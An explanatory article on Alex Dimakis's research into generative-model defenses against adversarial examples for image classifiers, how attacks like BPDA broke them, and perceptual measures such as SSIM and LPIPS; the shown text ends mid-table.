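# Alex Dimakis's work on generative-model defenses and perceptual measures of adversarial robustness

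## December 2017: cleaning images by projecting them onto a generative model

Between 2017 and 2019, the computer scientist Alex Dimakis worked with students and colleagues on two questions about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, although a person would still give them the original label. The first was whether a generative model, a neural network that produces realistic images, can clean such inputs before they reach the classifier. The second was how to measure whether a person would notice the change. Dimakis was then at the University of Texas at Austin. He is now a professor at UC Berkeley and CSO of Bespoke Labs, which builds training environments for AI agents.

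### Background

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups with discovering in 2013 that ordinary gradient optimization also finds them for neural networks. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the classifier's loss, which measures its error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once, moving every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, takes many steps and moves the image back inside a permitted bound after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

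The bound is usually a limit on a norm of the change. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. A threat model combines the bound with an assumption about what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier and any defense in full. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the answers. That is often enough, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. The attacker trains a substitute model on the answers, creates adversarial examples that fool it, and submits them to the real system.

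Adversarial training, one of the few defenses that NIST regards as having held up, means training a classifier on attacks made against it as it learns. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. The inner maximization is the attack. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that each step uses the attacked image instead of the clean one. For continuously differentiable functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that this is a valid way to reduce the worst-case loss. The method takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

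A generator is a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). It may come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it trains against a second network that classifies images as real or generated, or from a variational autoencoder (VAE), where it trains alongside an encoder that maps images to codes. A code of 100 numbers can produce a small color photograph made up of about 12,000 numbers. A generator's range is the set of all images it can produce.

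### Adversarial noise as measurement noise

In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Andrew Ilyas and Constantinos Daskalakis at MIT and Ajil Jalal, Eirini Asteri and Dimakis at Austin proposed using a generator as a filter in front of a classifier. They guessed that adversarial examples exist because natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, called the "manifold" of natural images. A small perturbation can move an image off the manifold in any of thousands of directions, and the classifier has had no training there, so its output can be almost anything.

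In the lecture slides *Deep Generative models for Inverse Problems*, Dimakis illustrated the guess with a cat detector. Following the detector's gradient from a photograph of a man raises the "cat" probability from 0.01 to 0.998 while the image stays close to the original. The search leaves the manifold without producing an image of a cat. In earlier work, the group had run its gradient searches over latent codes instead of pixels, so the searches could not leave the generator's range. Dimakis took this to suggest that the range might contain no adversarial examples. If so, projecting an input onto the range, which means replacing it with the closest image there, would be a defense.

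The projection method comes from that earlier work, *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017), which reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. The measurements are y = Ax* + e, where x* is the unknown image, A is a known matrix and e is noise. Infinitely many images fit the data, so any method must assume something about x*. The usual assumption is sparsity, meaning that most of the image's coefficients are zero in a suitable basis. Bora and colleagues instead assumed that x* lies near the range of a generator G. They held the generator's weights fixed and ran gradient descent on its input z to make ‖AG(z) − y‖² small.

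They proved that the answer is nearly as good as the generator allows. For a generator with d layers of ReLU units and a code of k numbers, producing images of n numbers, on the order of kd log n random measurements suffice, with high probability, for the reconstruction G(ẑ) to satisfy

‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 · min over z of ‖G(z) − x*‖ + 3‖e‖ + 2τ

The first term is representation error, the distance from the true image to the closest one in the range. The second comes from the noise, and τ is the amount by which gradient descent misses the best fit. On handwritten digits, their method did as well with 25 measurements as Lasso, the standard sparse method, with 400. It stopped improving after 100 measurements because its output cannot leave the range, and Lasso was more accurate with more than 500.

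Cleaning an adversarial example is the special case in which A is the identity matrix, so that every pixel is observed, and the attacker's perturbation δ takes the place of the noise. By the triangle inequality, the best projection is within the representation error plus 2‖δ‖ of the original image. This bounds only the distance, and a classifier's decision boundary can run between two very close images, so the theory of reconstruction doesn't rule out a cleaned image on the wrong side of the boundary.

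### Invert-and-Classify

The defense, called Invert-and-Classify (INC), works on one input x at a time. It starts from a random code z and runs gradient descent on z to minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂, typically for more than 2,000 steps. This produces a code z*. If the distance between G(z*) and x is at least η, a threshold the defender sets, the system rejects the input as unnatural. Otherwise it passes G(z*) to the classifier and returns that answer. The classifier never receives x itself and needs no retraining. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa independently developed a very similar method, Defense-GAN, at about the same time.

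Ilyas and colleagues tested INC on two datasets. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they used the decoder of a VAE with a 20-number code as the generator. For CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, shrunk here to 64 by 64 pixels, they trained a BEGAN, a type of GAN, with a 128-number code. The task for these photographs was to classify the person's gender.

The rejection step probably adds little protection. Bora and colleagues had measured how far real CelebA faces lie from the range of their own generator, a different GAN, and found a mean squared distance of 0.020 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.05 on the same scale has a mean squared size of 0.0025. With a generator of that quality, projection alters a face far more than the attack does, and a threshold loose enough to let ordinary faces through would let attacked ones through too. INC's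 pseudocode omits rejection and classifies every projected image, so any protection it gives has to come from the projection.

On CelebA, Ilyas and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Input | Classifier alone | With INC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 97% | 84% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 1% | 82% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 0% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0% | 77% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ0 | 0% | 65% |
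| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0% | 66% |

(The ℓ0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack limits how many pixels change.) The defense raised the classifier's accuracy on FGSM images from 1% to within two points of its accuracy on clean images under the same defense. But it also raised the error rate on unaltered photographs from 3% to 16% (first row). Representation error is the likely cause, since a generator that cannot quite reproduce a face may lose details that the classifier relies on.

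In every attack in the table, the attacker had full access to the classifier's gradients but ignored the projection step. The results therefore show that projection removes perturbations designed against the classifier alone. This is a much weaker claim than resistance to a white-box attacker, who would look for a perturbation that survives projection.

### Attacks that took the projection into account

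Ilyas and colleagues were aware of this and tried to attack the whole system. The direct approach is to send gradients back through the projection, and they argued that INC is inherently harder to attack this way than earlier defenses. Defenses such as MagNet had cleaned images in a single differentiable pass through a trained network, and Carlini and Wagner had broken them by computing gradients through that network. INC's projection is an optimization procedure, which Ilyas and colleagues described as non-differentiable. In principle, an attacker can "unfold" it by treating its thousands of descent steps as the layers of one enormous network, but they could not make such an attack work. Their failure is evidence that the computation is hard, but it doesn't show whether adversarial examples for the full system exist.

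They then tried two ways around the missing gradient. In the first, they trained an ordinary differentiable network as a substitute for the whole of INC, using CelebA images labeled with INC's predictions. They also trained it on images that were adversarial for the inner classifier. They attacked the substitute with FGSM and with 20 steps of the Basic Iterative Method, a close relative of PGD, at four values of ε from 0.01 to 0.2. Few of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled INC.

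The second was a combined attack, which replaced only the projection, using a convolutional encoder that learned to predict an image's latent code in one pass. The encoder, generator and classifier then formed a single differentiable network, which the authors attacked. This network was easy to break, but the resulting images typically failed against INC. According to the authors, the perturbation fooled the encoder into predicting a code whose image belonged to the wrong class, but codes that matched the input better and gave the right class still existed, and gradient descent found them.

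Both attacks relied on transfer from a substitute model to INC, so they may have failed because the substitutes were poor approximations rather than because INC is robust. A substitute can match INC's answers on a set of faces and still have a different decision boundary.

### A version without a trained generator

ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes of objects and animals, was too varied for the generators of 2017, so INC had no suitable generator to project onto. The paper instead used the Deep Image Prior, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky had introduced the month before. This method feeds a fixed random latent code to an untrained convolutional network and adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent until the output resembles the input image. The network reproduces natural structure before it reproduces noise, so stopping early gives a cleaned image.

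An attack of 20 Basic Iterative Method steps at ε = 0.01 cut ResNet152's accuracy on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images from 71% to 5%. Cleaning the attacked images with the Deep Image Prior raised it to 49%. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was 2% without the defense and 40% with it, and at ε = 0.1 it was 1% without and 30% with. On unattacked images, the defense lowered accuracy from 71% to 52%, a larger drop than on CelebA. Here too, the attacks targeted the unprotected classifier.

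The stopping point is another weakness, because the network reconstructs the adversarial noise along with the image if the optimization runs too long. The authors allowed up to 500 steps for the two weaker attacks but had to stop at 100 against ε = 0.1, and the shorter run reduced clean accuracy further, to 35%. They tuned the number of steps by experiment to the strength of the attack, which a defender in practice would not know in advance.

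*Fortified Networks* (2018), a paper on cleaning a classifier's hidden layers instead of its input images, listed the lack of a special training procedure as an advantage of the variant but doubted that it would work broadly. A convolutional network can itself produce adversarial images, and projecting onto the set of images such a network can produce gives no protection against them.

### The authors' own warning

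The same objection applies to INC with a trained generator, and Ilyas and colleagues tested it themselves. If the generator's range contains two nearly identical images that the classifier labels differently, projection cannot help, because it leaves both images unchanged. They searched directly for such pairs. They called this an overpowered attack because it can choose both latent codes freely, whereas a real attacker has to start from a given image and does not control where the projection ends up.

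They ran the search on CelebA for 10,000 steps. Of the pairs it returned, 93% were valid, meaning the two images differed by a mean squared distance of less than 0.0005. The classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of the valid pairs. So the hope that the range would be free of adversarial examples was wrong, at least for this classifier and generator.

The pairs looked different from ordinary adversarial examples. Many showed faces with features of both sexes, and the two images often differed in a meaningful way, such as a trace of facial hair or slightly wider eyes. Some were ambiguous even to human observers. The authors objected to the classifier's confidence. A borderline face has to fall on one side or the other, so a change of label there is arguably not an error, but the classifier went from near certainty in one label to near certainty in the other over a difference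 that no reasonable person would think justified it.

When they fed the pairs into the complete INC system, no pair produced different labels. They attributed this to error in the projection. Gradient descent, given G(z), does not return exactly z, so the classifier received a slightly different image from the one the search had found, and the adversarial pairs were rare enough for a small random shift to miss them. They did not present this as a strength of the defense, writing that they "would not hope to base its security on the noise" of an imperfect optimizer. They then set about changing the classifier.

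They retrained the classifier with adversarial training inside the generator's range. At each training step, they ran 500 steps of the pair search and added the classifier's disagreement on the resulting pairs to its usual loss. When they repeated the full attack on the retrained classifier, every pair was valid and 22% still received different labels. But the disagreements were much milder, with the average KL divergence, which measures how much the classifier's two output distributions differ, falling from 2.47 to 0.08. The retrained classifier kept its 97% accuracy on clean images when used without the projection step.

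## 2018 to 2019: how the projection defense was broken and what its authors built instead

The tests of December 2017 did not show whether an attacker who knew about the projection could defeat it. Researchers answered this question mainly by testing Defense-GAN, the very similar method from the University of Maryland. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) ran the projection for 200 steps from each of ten random starting codes, and tested the defense on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

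Defense-GAN claimed robustness to white-box attacks, which INC had not. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 cut one digit classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7% without the defense, but only to 98.8% with it. The paper credited the descent loop, which an attacker would have to unfold. When the loop was shortened to 25 steps, accuracy under the same attack fell to 94.7%, and the paper concluded that a longer loop gives more robustness. But a longer loop also makes the attacker's gradient harder to compute, so it may only have weakened the attack. The paper's black-box tests, which need no gradient from the defense, support this explanation. In those tests, accuracy fell once the loop passed a certain length, because the search began to reproduce the adversarial noise.

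### Gradient masking

A defense masks gradients when it leaves an attacker without a useful gradient to follow, although adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked nine defenses accepted at ICLR that year for this problem. Seven depended on gradient masking, and they completely broke all of those except Defense-GAN. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not depend on it.

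They listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on distortion fall short of 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Defense-GAN's own results showed the third sign. With no limit on distortion, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable model on 30% of images and the strongest model on under 5%. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with a picture of a 7, so these failures mean that the attack's search got stuck.

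Athalye and colleagues used three techniques to get around the problem. The first, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), deals with a cleaning step g that has no usable gradient. A cleaner is supposed to change its input only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and its derivative is roughly that of the identity function. The attacker runs the real defense forward to get g(x), computes the gradient of the classifier f at that point, and applies it to x as if the cleaning step were absent:

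gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step of BPDA is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Song and colleagues had designed PixelDefend to move an image to the most probable one nearby, according to a generative model called PixelCNN. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, at ε = 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, and dismissed attacks on the full system as requiring too much computation. BPDA cut the accuracy to 9%.

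BPDA also suggests why the 2017 attempts on INC failed. In their combined attack, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the projection with an encoder on both the forward and backward passes, so they were attacking a different system. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the cleaning step on both passes, instead of keeping the real one in the forward pass as BPDA does, was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against another defense.

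The second technique, expectation over transformation, is an attack on defenses that use randomness. The attacker follows the average gradient over many random draws instead of the gradient for a single draw. This reduced the accuracy of one defense, which randomly resized and padded each image, from 32.8% to 0%. The defense's authors had called an attack over all the possible random choices computationally impossible.

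The third, reparameterization, is for defenses that contain a long optimization loop. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), choosing h so that the loop leaves h(z) unchanged, and searches over z. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the loop. For a defense that projects onto a generator's range, the natural choice of h is the generator.

### The two attacks on Defense-GAN

Athalye and colleagues first attacked an idealized Defense-GAN with a perfect projector. Starting from the latent code closest to a real digit x, they minimized

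‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier gets the image wrong, and c sets how much that matters relative to closeness. The image G(z) is already in the range, so a perfect projector returns it unchanged and the classifier makes the same mistake. They ran 50,000 iterations per image, in under a minute each, and succeeded every time. The mean distortion was an ℓ2 norm of about 2.1, or 1.46 times what they needed to fool the classifier with no defense at all.

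These images did not fool Defense-GAN as implemented. As with the adversarial pairs in INC, the inexact projection shifted them slightly, which was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the implementation and reduced its accuracy to 55%. Their summary lists the accuracy of the underlying principle as 0% and attributes the difference to imperfections in the projection.

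Athalye and colleagues mentioned INC in an appendix, where they wrote that Ilyas and colleagues had developed a nearly identical approach, had also found it vulnerable to the first of these attacks, and had made it more robust with adversarial training. They did not evaluate the adversarially trained version. So in 2018 there was strong evidence against projection as a principle, a partial break of one implementation, and no outside test of the adversarial training that the 2017 paper had added as a fix. When Athalye and colleagues' paper won a best-paper award at the ICML conference, Carlini used the award talk to challenge others to break Defense-GAN fully.

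### The 2019 rewrite

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues replaced their paper with a heavily rewritten version under the same title, with Jalal as first author and Asteri no longer listed. They still describe INC, but call it ineffective in the section heading and write in a footnote that it is "not a defense we propose to use, but a prop" for developing an attack. The overpowered attack, which they had used in 2017 to test the defense, became the paper's main contribution.

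The rewrite derives that attack from INC's own rules. Suppose that x is a real image and x′ is the attacker's version of it, at most ε away. INC rejects anything that lies η or more from its projection, so if it accepts both images, their projections G(z) and G(z′) are each within η of the image they came from. By the triangle inequality,

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε

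For every successful attack on INC, there are therefore two latent codes whose images are within 2η + ε of each other but produce very different classifier outputs. The overpowered attack searches for the pair within this distance whose outputs differ most. If that difference is small, INC is safe however badly gradient descent performs the projection, because the argument relies only on INC having accepted the result.

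Finding a bad pair does not prove that an attacker can exploit it, because the pair need not correspond to any real image. The bound is also loose when the generator is poor. For CelebA, the authors set (2η + ε)² to 0.0002 per color value. If their generator reproduced real faces only as well as the one Bora and colleagues had measured, an accurate η would make this figure at least a hundred times larger. Bad pairs within the authors' limit are still a real weakness, but finding none there would not show that INC is safe.

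The rewritten paper is inconsistent about how badly INC itself fails. It reports that the overpowered attack reduces INC's accuracy to 0%, and its CelebA table gives the same figure. Yet it also repeats the 2017 finding that none of the CelebA pairs produced different labels when run through the complete system. The 0% most likely comes from classifying the generated images directly, as if the projection were perfect. If so, it is the same kind of result as the first attack on Defense-GAN.

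### Breaking Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN was a fairer test, because the attacker had to start from real MNIST images and beat the projection as implemented. The authors kept the search over latent codes but made it tolerate the projection's errors. For an image x with correct label y, they looked for the z that maximizes

average over τ of L( C(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y ), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

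C is the classifier, and L is the margin by which the best wrong label outscores the right one. The vector τ is random noise, rescaled to length σ, and 784 is the number of pixels in an MNIST image. This is expectation over transformation, where the noise simulates the unpredictable shift that gradient descent adds. An image scores well only if the images around it are also misclassified, which makes it likely to stay misclassified after the projection. The authors averaged over 100 noise samples at each step.

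They attacked two configurations. The first, which Athalye and colleagues had used, projects with 20,000 descent steps and 20 restarts. With σ = 0.5, the attack cut its accuracy from 55% to 3%. The second was the original configuration, with 200 steps and ten restarts, whose reconstructions vary much more from run to run. For this one they tried values of σ from 1 to 3.5 for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes Defense-GAN as broken by this attack.

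The budget was large. A limit of 0.0051 per pixel over 784 pixels is an ℓ2 norm of about 4.0. This matches the conversion used by Athalye and colleagues, who equated 0.0019 per pixel with a norm of 1.45, their mean for fooling an undefended classifier. (One draft of the 2019 text gives the limit as a squared distance of 0.02, a norm of only 0.14, which matches neither this conversion nor the pseudocode.) The adversarial training experiments later in the same paper allowed a norm of 1.5. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a real MNIST 3 and a real 7 that are only 4.86 apart, so a perturbation of 4.0 to the right pixels can go most of the way from one digit to another.

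The two papers also describe the 0.0051 figure differently. Athalye and colleagues called it the maximum distortion among their successful attacks, while a footnote in the rewrite treats it as an average. The difference matters for comparing 55% with 3%, since an attacker who only has to meet an average can distort the hardest images more. It probably doesn't matter for the verdict on Defense-GAN, which had claimed robustness to the Carlini-Wagner attack with no limit on distortion.

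### The new Robust Manifold Defense

In the rewrite, the name "Robust Manifold Defense" refers to a way of training a classifier. It extends the adversarial training inside the generator's range that the authors had tried on CelebA in 2017. The objective is

min over θ of [ μ · (worst disagreement on a latent pair) + (1 − μ) · (average loss on the training images) ]

where θ is the classifier's weights, μ is a number between 0 and 1, and the worst pair is over all z and z′ with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε. The authors argued that searching over latent codes should make the inner problem easier, because a code has far fewer numbers than an image. It also lets the attack use images that are not in the training set. They acknowledged that a poor generator would make the attacker too powerful and the classifier too cautious.

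On CelebA, they reported that accuracy with the retrained classifier behind the INC projection rose from 84% to 90% on clean images and from 70% to 84% under PGD at ε = 0.05. Against the stronger FGSM attack, it fell from 80% to 77%. The FGSM figures for the original classifier are the same as in 2017, so these attacks most likely still ignored the projection.

On MNIST, they alternated the two kinds of adversarial training. They first trained a classifier on PGD attacks with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5. Then they used the overpowered attack to find 50 latent pairs, took one small gradient step to reduce the classifier's disagreement on them, and ran five more epochs (passes through the training data) of PGD training. They repeated this cycle about ten times. Using more latent pairs gave worse results, because the classifier fitted itself to artifacts of the generator and could end up guessing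 at random.

They compared the result with plain PGD training and with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly weighs clean accuracy against robustness. All three had trained with a budget of 1.5. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that each classifier still got right under attack:

| PGD attack on the test set | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
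|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| Norm 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| Norm 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| Norm 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

The authors called this the most robust known MNIST classifier. The gain is surprising because training on latent pairs took only about ten gradient steps in all. They hypothesized that PGD training settles into a local minimum, where the classifier is 100% robust on the training images but only near 90% on the test images, and that the latent pairs move it out of that minimum so that further PGD training finds a better one. If so, another kind of disturbance might work as well. The comparison has no control that received random disturbances of the same size, or just the extra epochs.

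### Does safety on the range protect real images?

The authors gave a theoretical reason for training on latent pairs. They used the triangle inequality to argue that if real images lie close to the generator's range, a classifier with no adversarial pairs in that range also has no adversarial examples near real images.

The argument works for INC, where the classifier receives only images from the range, but not for a classifier that receives the input directly, as the MNIST classifier does. The triangle inequality shows that an attacked image x′ has a neighbor G(z′) in the range, but it limits only the distance between the two images, so the classifier can still label G(z′) correctly and x′ incorrectly. A classifier could even label every image in the range correctly but change its answer whenever a change to one background pixel took the image out of the range. It would pass the overpowered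 test perfectly and have no robustness. Ruling this out would also require a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change between the range and the images around it.

The gap matters in practice because off-range perturbations were the reason for projecting. In an MNIST example from *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), the adversarial perturbation was entirely perpendicular to the data manifold. Training on latent pairs alone would never include such an input. The PGD half of the training does, since it perturbs real images in any direction, so the MNIST result neither depends on the faulty step nor supports it.

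### Is the MNIST result real robustness?

When the attack budget rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the plain PGD classifier lost about 14 points of accuracy, TRADES lost about 22, and the Robust Manifold Defense lost one. The authors presented this as good robustness beyond the budget used in training. However, the fifth of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs is that a larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

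If the table is right, the classifier fails on 3.7% of test images within a distance of 1.5, but on only another 1% between 1.5 and 2.5. That would be odd, because the number of vulnerable images should keep climbing with distance, as it does for the other two classifiers. Some errors at 2.5 are also unavoidable. Goodfellow's 3 and 7 are 4.86 apart, so the image halfway between them is within 2.5 of both, and any label a classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one of them. Such close pairs may be rare enough for 95% accuracy to be possible, but they show that a budget of 2.5 is not small for this dataset.

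Going from 40 to 100 PGD steps barely changed the result in the table, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the same would happen if the attack had got stuck early. PGD has failed in this way on MNIST classifiers before. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) examines one that was trained on ℓ∞ attacks and seemed robust to ℓ2 attacks as well. The classifier's loss was flat nearly everywhere, like a step function, and gradient-free attacks found ℓ2 adversarial examples that gradient attacks had missed. But the same paper found that classifiers trained directly on ℓ2 attacks did appear robust to them. The Robust Manifold Defense was also trained on ℓ2 attacks, so the known cause of gradient masking on MNIST may not apply to it.

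A gradient-free attack would be a natural check for masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that masking doesn't affect black-box attacks, so they should do worse than gradient attacks on a sound classifier. If they do better, the gradients are misleading. FGSM would be another simple test, because it uses only the sign of the gradient and can succeed where PGD stalls on very small gradients. For that reason, one adversarially trained network in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* resisted PGD but was less robust to FGSM. In one outside test of the Robust Manifold Defense on MNIST, an iterative form of FGSM with ε = 0.2 caused errors on 36% of digits. This doesn't settle whether the classifier's gradients are masked, because the attack also relies on gradients and, if ε is the usual per-pixel limit, allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 5.6, more than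 twice the largest budget in the table. Masking is still an inference from the shape of the results, and the 96% is best read as accuracy against PGD alone.

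## 2019: measuring whether a person would notice the change

All of these attack budgets use an ℓp norm to measure how visible a change is, an approach Dimakis and his co-authors had doubted from the start. In the December 2017 paper, Ilyas and colleagues noted that small rotations also fool classifiers, and they proposed a broader definition based on the legal idea of a "reasonable person". Two images form an adversarial example if a reasonable person would put both in the same class but the classifier gives significantly different outputs. If someone defaces a stop sign so badly that a reasonable person could take it for another sign, the same mistake by the classifier does not count as a failure.

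No program can evaluate the 2017 definition of an adversarial example, because it depends on a person's judgment. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, February 2019), from Dimakis's group at Austin, replaced that judgment with computed measures of how alike two images look. The paper also narrowed the question to whether a person would notice the change at all. A small sticker on a stop sign is easy to notice but leaves it a stop sign, so it can produce an adversarial example under the 2017 definition but not under the 2019 one.

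### Why pixel norms fail

Suppose a 32-by-32 color photograph contains one vertical edge between black and white, and someone shifts the picture sideways by one pixel. The 32 pixels along the edge flip in all three color channels. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8. An additive attack that changes every color value by 8 levels out of 255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, has an ℓ2 norm of only 1.7.

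The same is true of real photographs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, gave two examples of slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images whose ℓ2 distance from the originals was at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4.

Their own experiments, with 399 participants, showed that a small norm does not guarantee similarity either. In one, a team member edited MNIST digits by hand to mislead both people and a classifier, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. Participants labeled 3% of these correctly, compared with 95% of the originals. In another, every altered CIFAR-10 image had an ℓ2 distance of exactly 6 from its original. Participants labeled 89% correctly when the attack started from an image with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, but 57% when it started from one with low SSIM.

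### SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM compares two images x and y through a small window that slides over both. In each window it multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure:

[ (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁) ] · [ (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂) ] · [ (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃) ]

Here μ is the mean pixel value in the window, σ is the standard deviation, and σxy is the covariance between the two images. The constants prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, so 1 − SSIM can be used as a distance.

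LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a neural network trained to classify photographs. Both images go through the network. At each layer and each position, the activations form a vector, which LPIPS rescales to length 1 so that only its direction counts. In the simplest version, the distance is

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂

where φ(x) collects the rescaled activations from all layers, adjusted for layer size. The original version also weights them to fit human judgments of similarity.

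Jordan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply such metrics to adversarial examples. This is wrong for SSIM. Sharif and colleagues, whose paper they cite, had used it to construct images a year earlier, and Rozsa, Rudd and Boult had based a similarity score for adversarial images on it in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016). The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also described that score, which aligns the altered image with the original before computing SSIM, so a small rotation lowers it only slightly. Plain SSIM lacks this step, and Sharif and colleagues found that one of their slightly transformed images scored only 0.36 on it. The claim appears to hold for LPIPS, since Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi credit Jordan and colleagues with the first use in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020).

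### Combining several kinds of change

Jordan and colleagues built attacks as chains of layers that each change the image in one way, within a set limit. An additive layer changes each color value by up to 8 levels. An affine layer rotates the image by up to 7.5 degrees or shifts it by up to 3.2 pixels. A flow layer samples each output pixel from its own location in the input image, up to 1.6 pixels from the usual one.

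That location usually falls between pixels, so the layer uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. The result varies continuously with the location, which gives the attacker a gradient that PGD can use to adjust the settings of all the layers together. A penalty on uneven flow keeps neighboring pixels moving in similar directions. The released code, mister_ed, is a toolbox for the PyTorch machine-learning library.

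They combined layers because addition and flow work best in different parts of an image. Flow can barely change a plain background, where neighboring pixels have nearly the same value, but at a sharp edge it can change a pixel far more than a small addition can.

They turned this into a theorem. Let δ be the additive limit and ε the flow limit in pixels. For a given pixel, let C be the largest difference in value between it and any of its eight neighbors. If the sampling point moves by εh horizontally and εv vertically, the pixel's value changes by at most

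C · (εh + εv − εh·εv) ≤ 2εC

If C < δ/(2ε), addition can change this pixel by δ, but flow cannot. Let E be the largest difference between a second pixel and any of the four neighbors that share a side with it. Moving the sampling point straight toward the neighbor with that difference changes the value by εE, which exceeds δ if E > δ/ε. Neither attack alone can produce an image that combines the full addition at the first pixel with this flow at the second.

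With δ = 8 and ε = 0.4, the theorem requires one pixel whose neighbors all differ from it by less than 10 gray levels, and another that differs from an adjacent pixel by at least 20. The proof actually needs a difference of more than 20, because at exactly 20 the flow changes the pixel by 8, which addition can match. In the paper's check of 384 random CIFAR-10 images, every image had both kinds of pixel. There is a larger gap between the proof and the main experiments. The proof assumes ε is at most 1, because it interpolates only between a pixel and its immediate neighbors, but the experiments allow 1.6.

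### Results on CIFAR-10

The theorem doesn't show that the extra images fool classifiers or escape notice. To test the first point, the authors trained networks on different attacks and measured their accuracy (in percent) under each:

| Trained on | Clean | Rotation + shift | Additive | Flow | Additive + flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 92.40 | 56.02 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| Additive | 81.28 | 58.91 | 38.14 | 14.02 | 5.42 |
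| Additive + rotation + shift | 83.53 | 70.27 | 34.29 | 16.05 | 4.97 |
| Flow | 83.62 | 71.41 | 0.36 | 23.90 | 0.07 |
| Additive + flow | 82.07 | 63.98 | 36.71 | 24.30 | 9.74 |

The network trained on additive attacks was 38% accurate against them, but only 14% accurate against flow attacks and 5% against the two combined. The paper called the attack styles "orthogonal" and concluded that the best defense against any attack is to train on that attack alone.

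The table mostly supports this. But the network trained on both addition and flow resisted flow slightly better than the one trained on flow alone, though the 0.4-point gap could be chance. No network was trained only on rotation and shift, and the one that resisted them best had been trained on flow. Training on addition also gave some protection against flow, raising accuracy from 2% to 14%, while training on flow gave almost none against addition.

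One result that fits the claim is misleading. A network trained on one-step FGSM attacks classified 95% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 90% of clean images, but only 0.5% of PGD images. It had learned to defeat the one-step method rather than to resist additive changes.

The combined attack was bound to be at least as strong as its parts, because it had both budgets in full. The more interesting question is whether it is stronger for the same visible distortion. The authors varied the two limits against the network trained on both attacks:

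| Additive limit (levels) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
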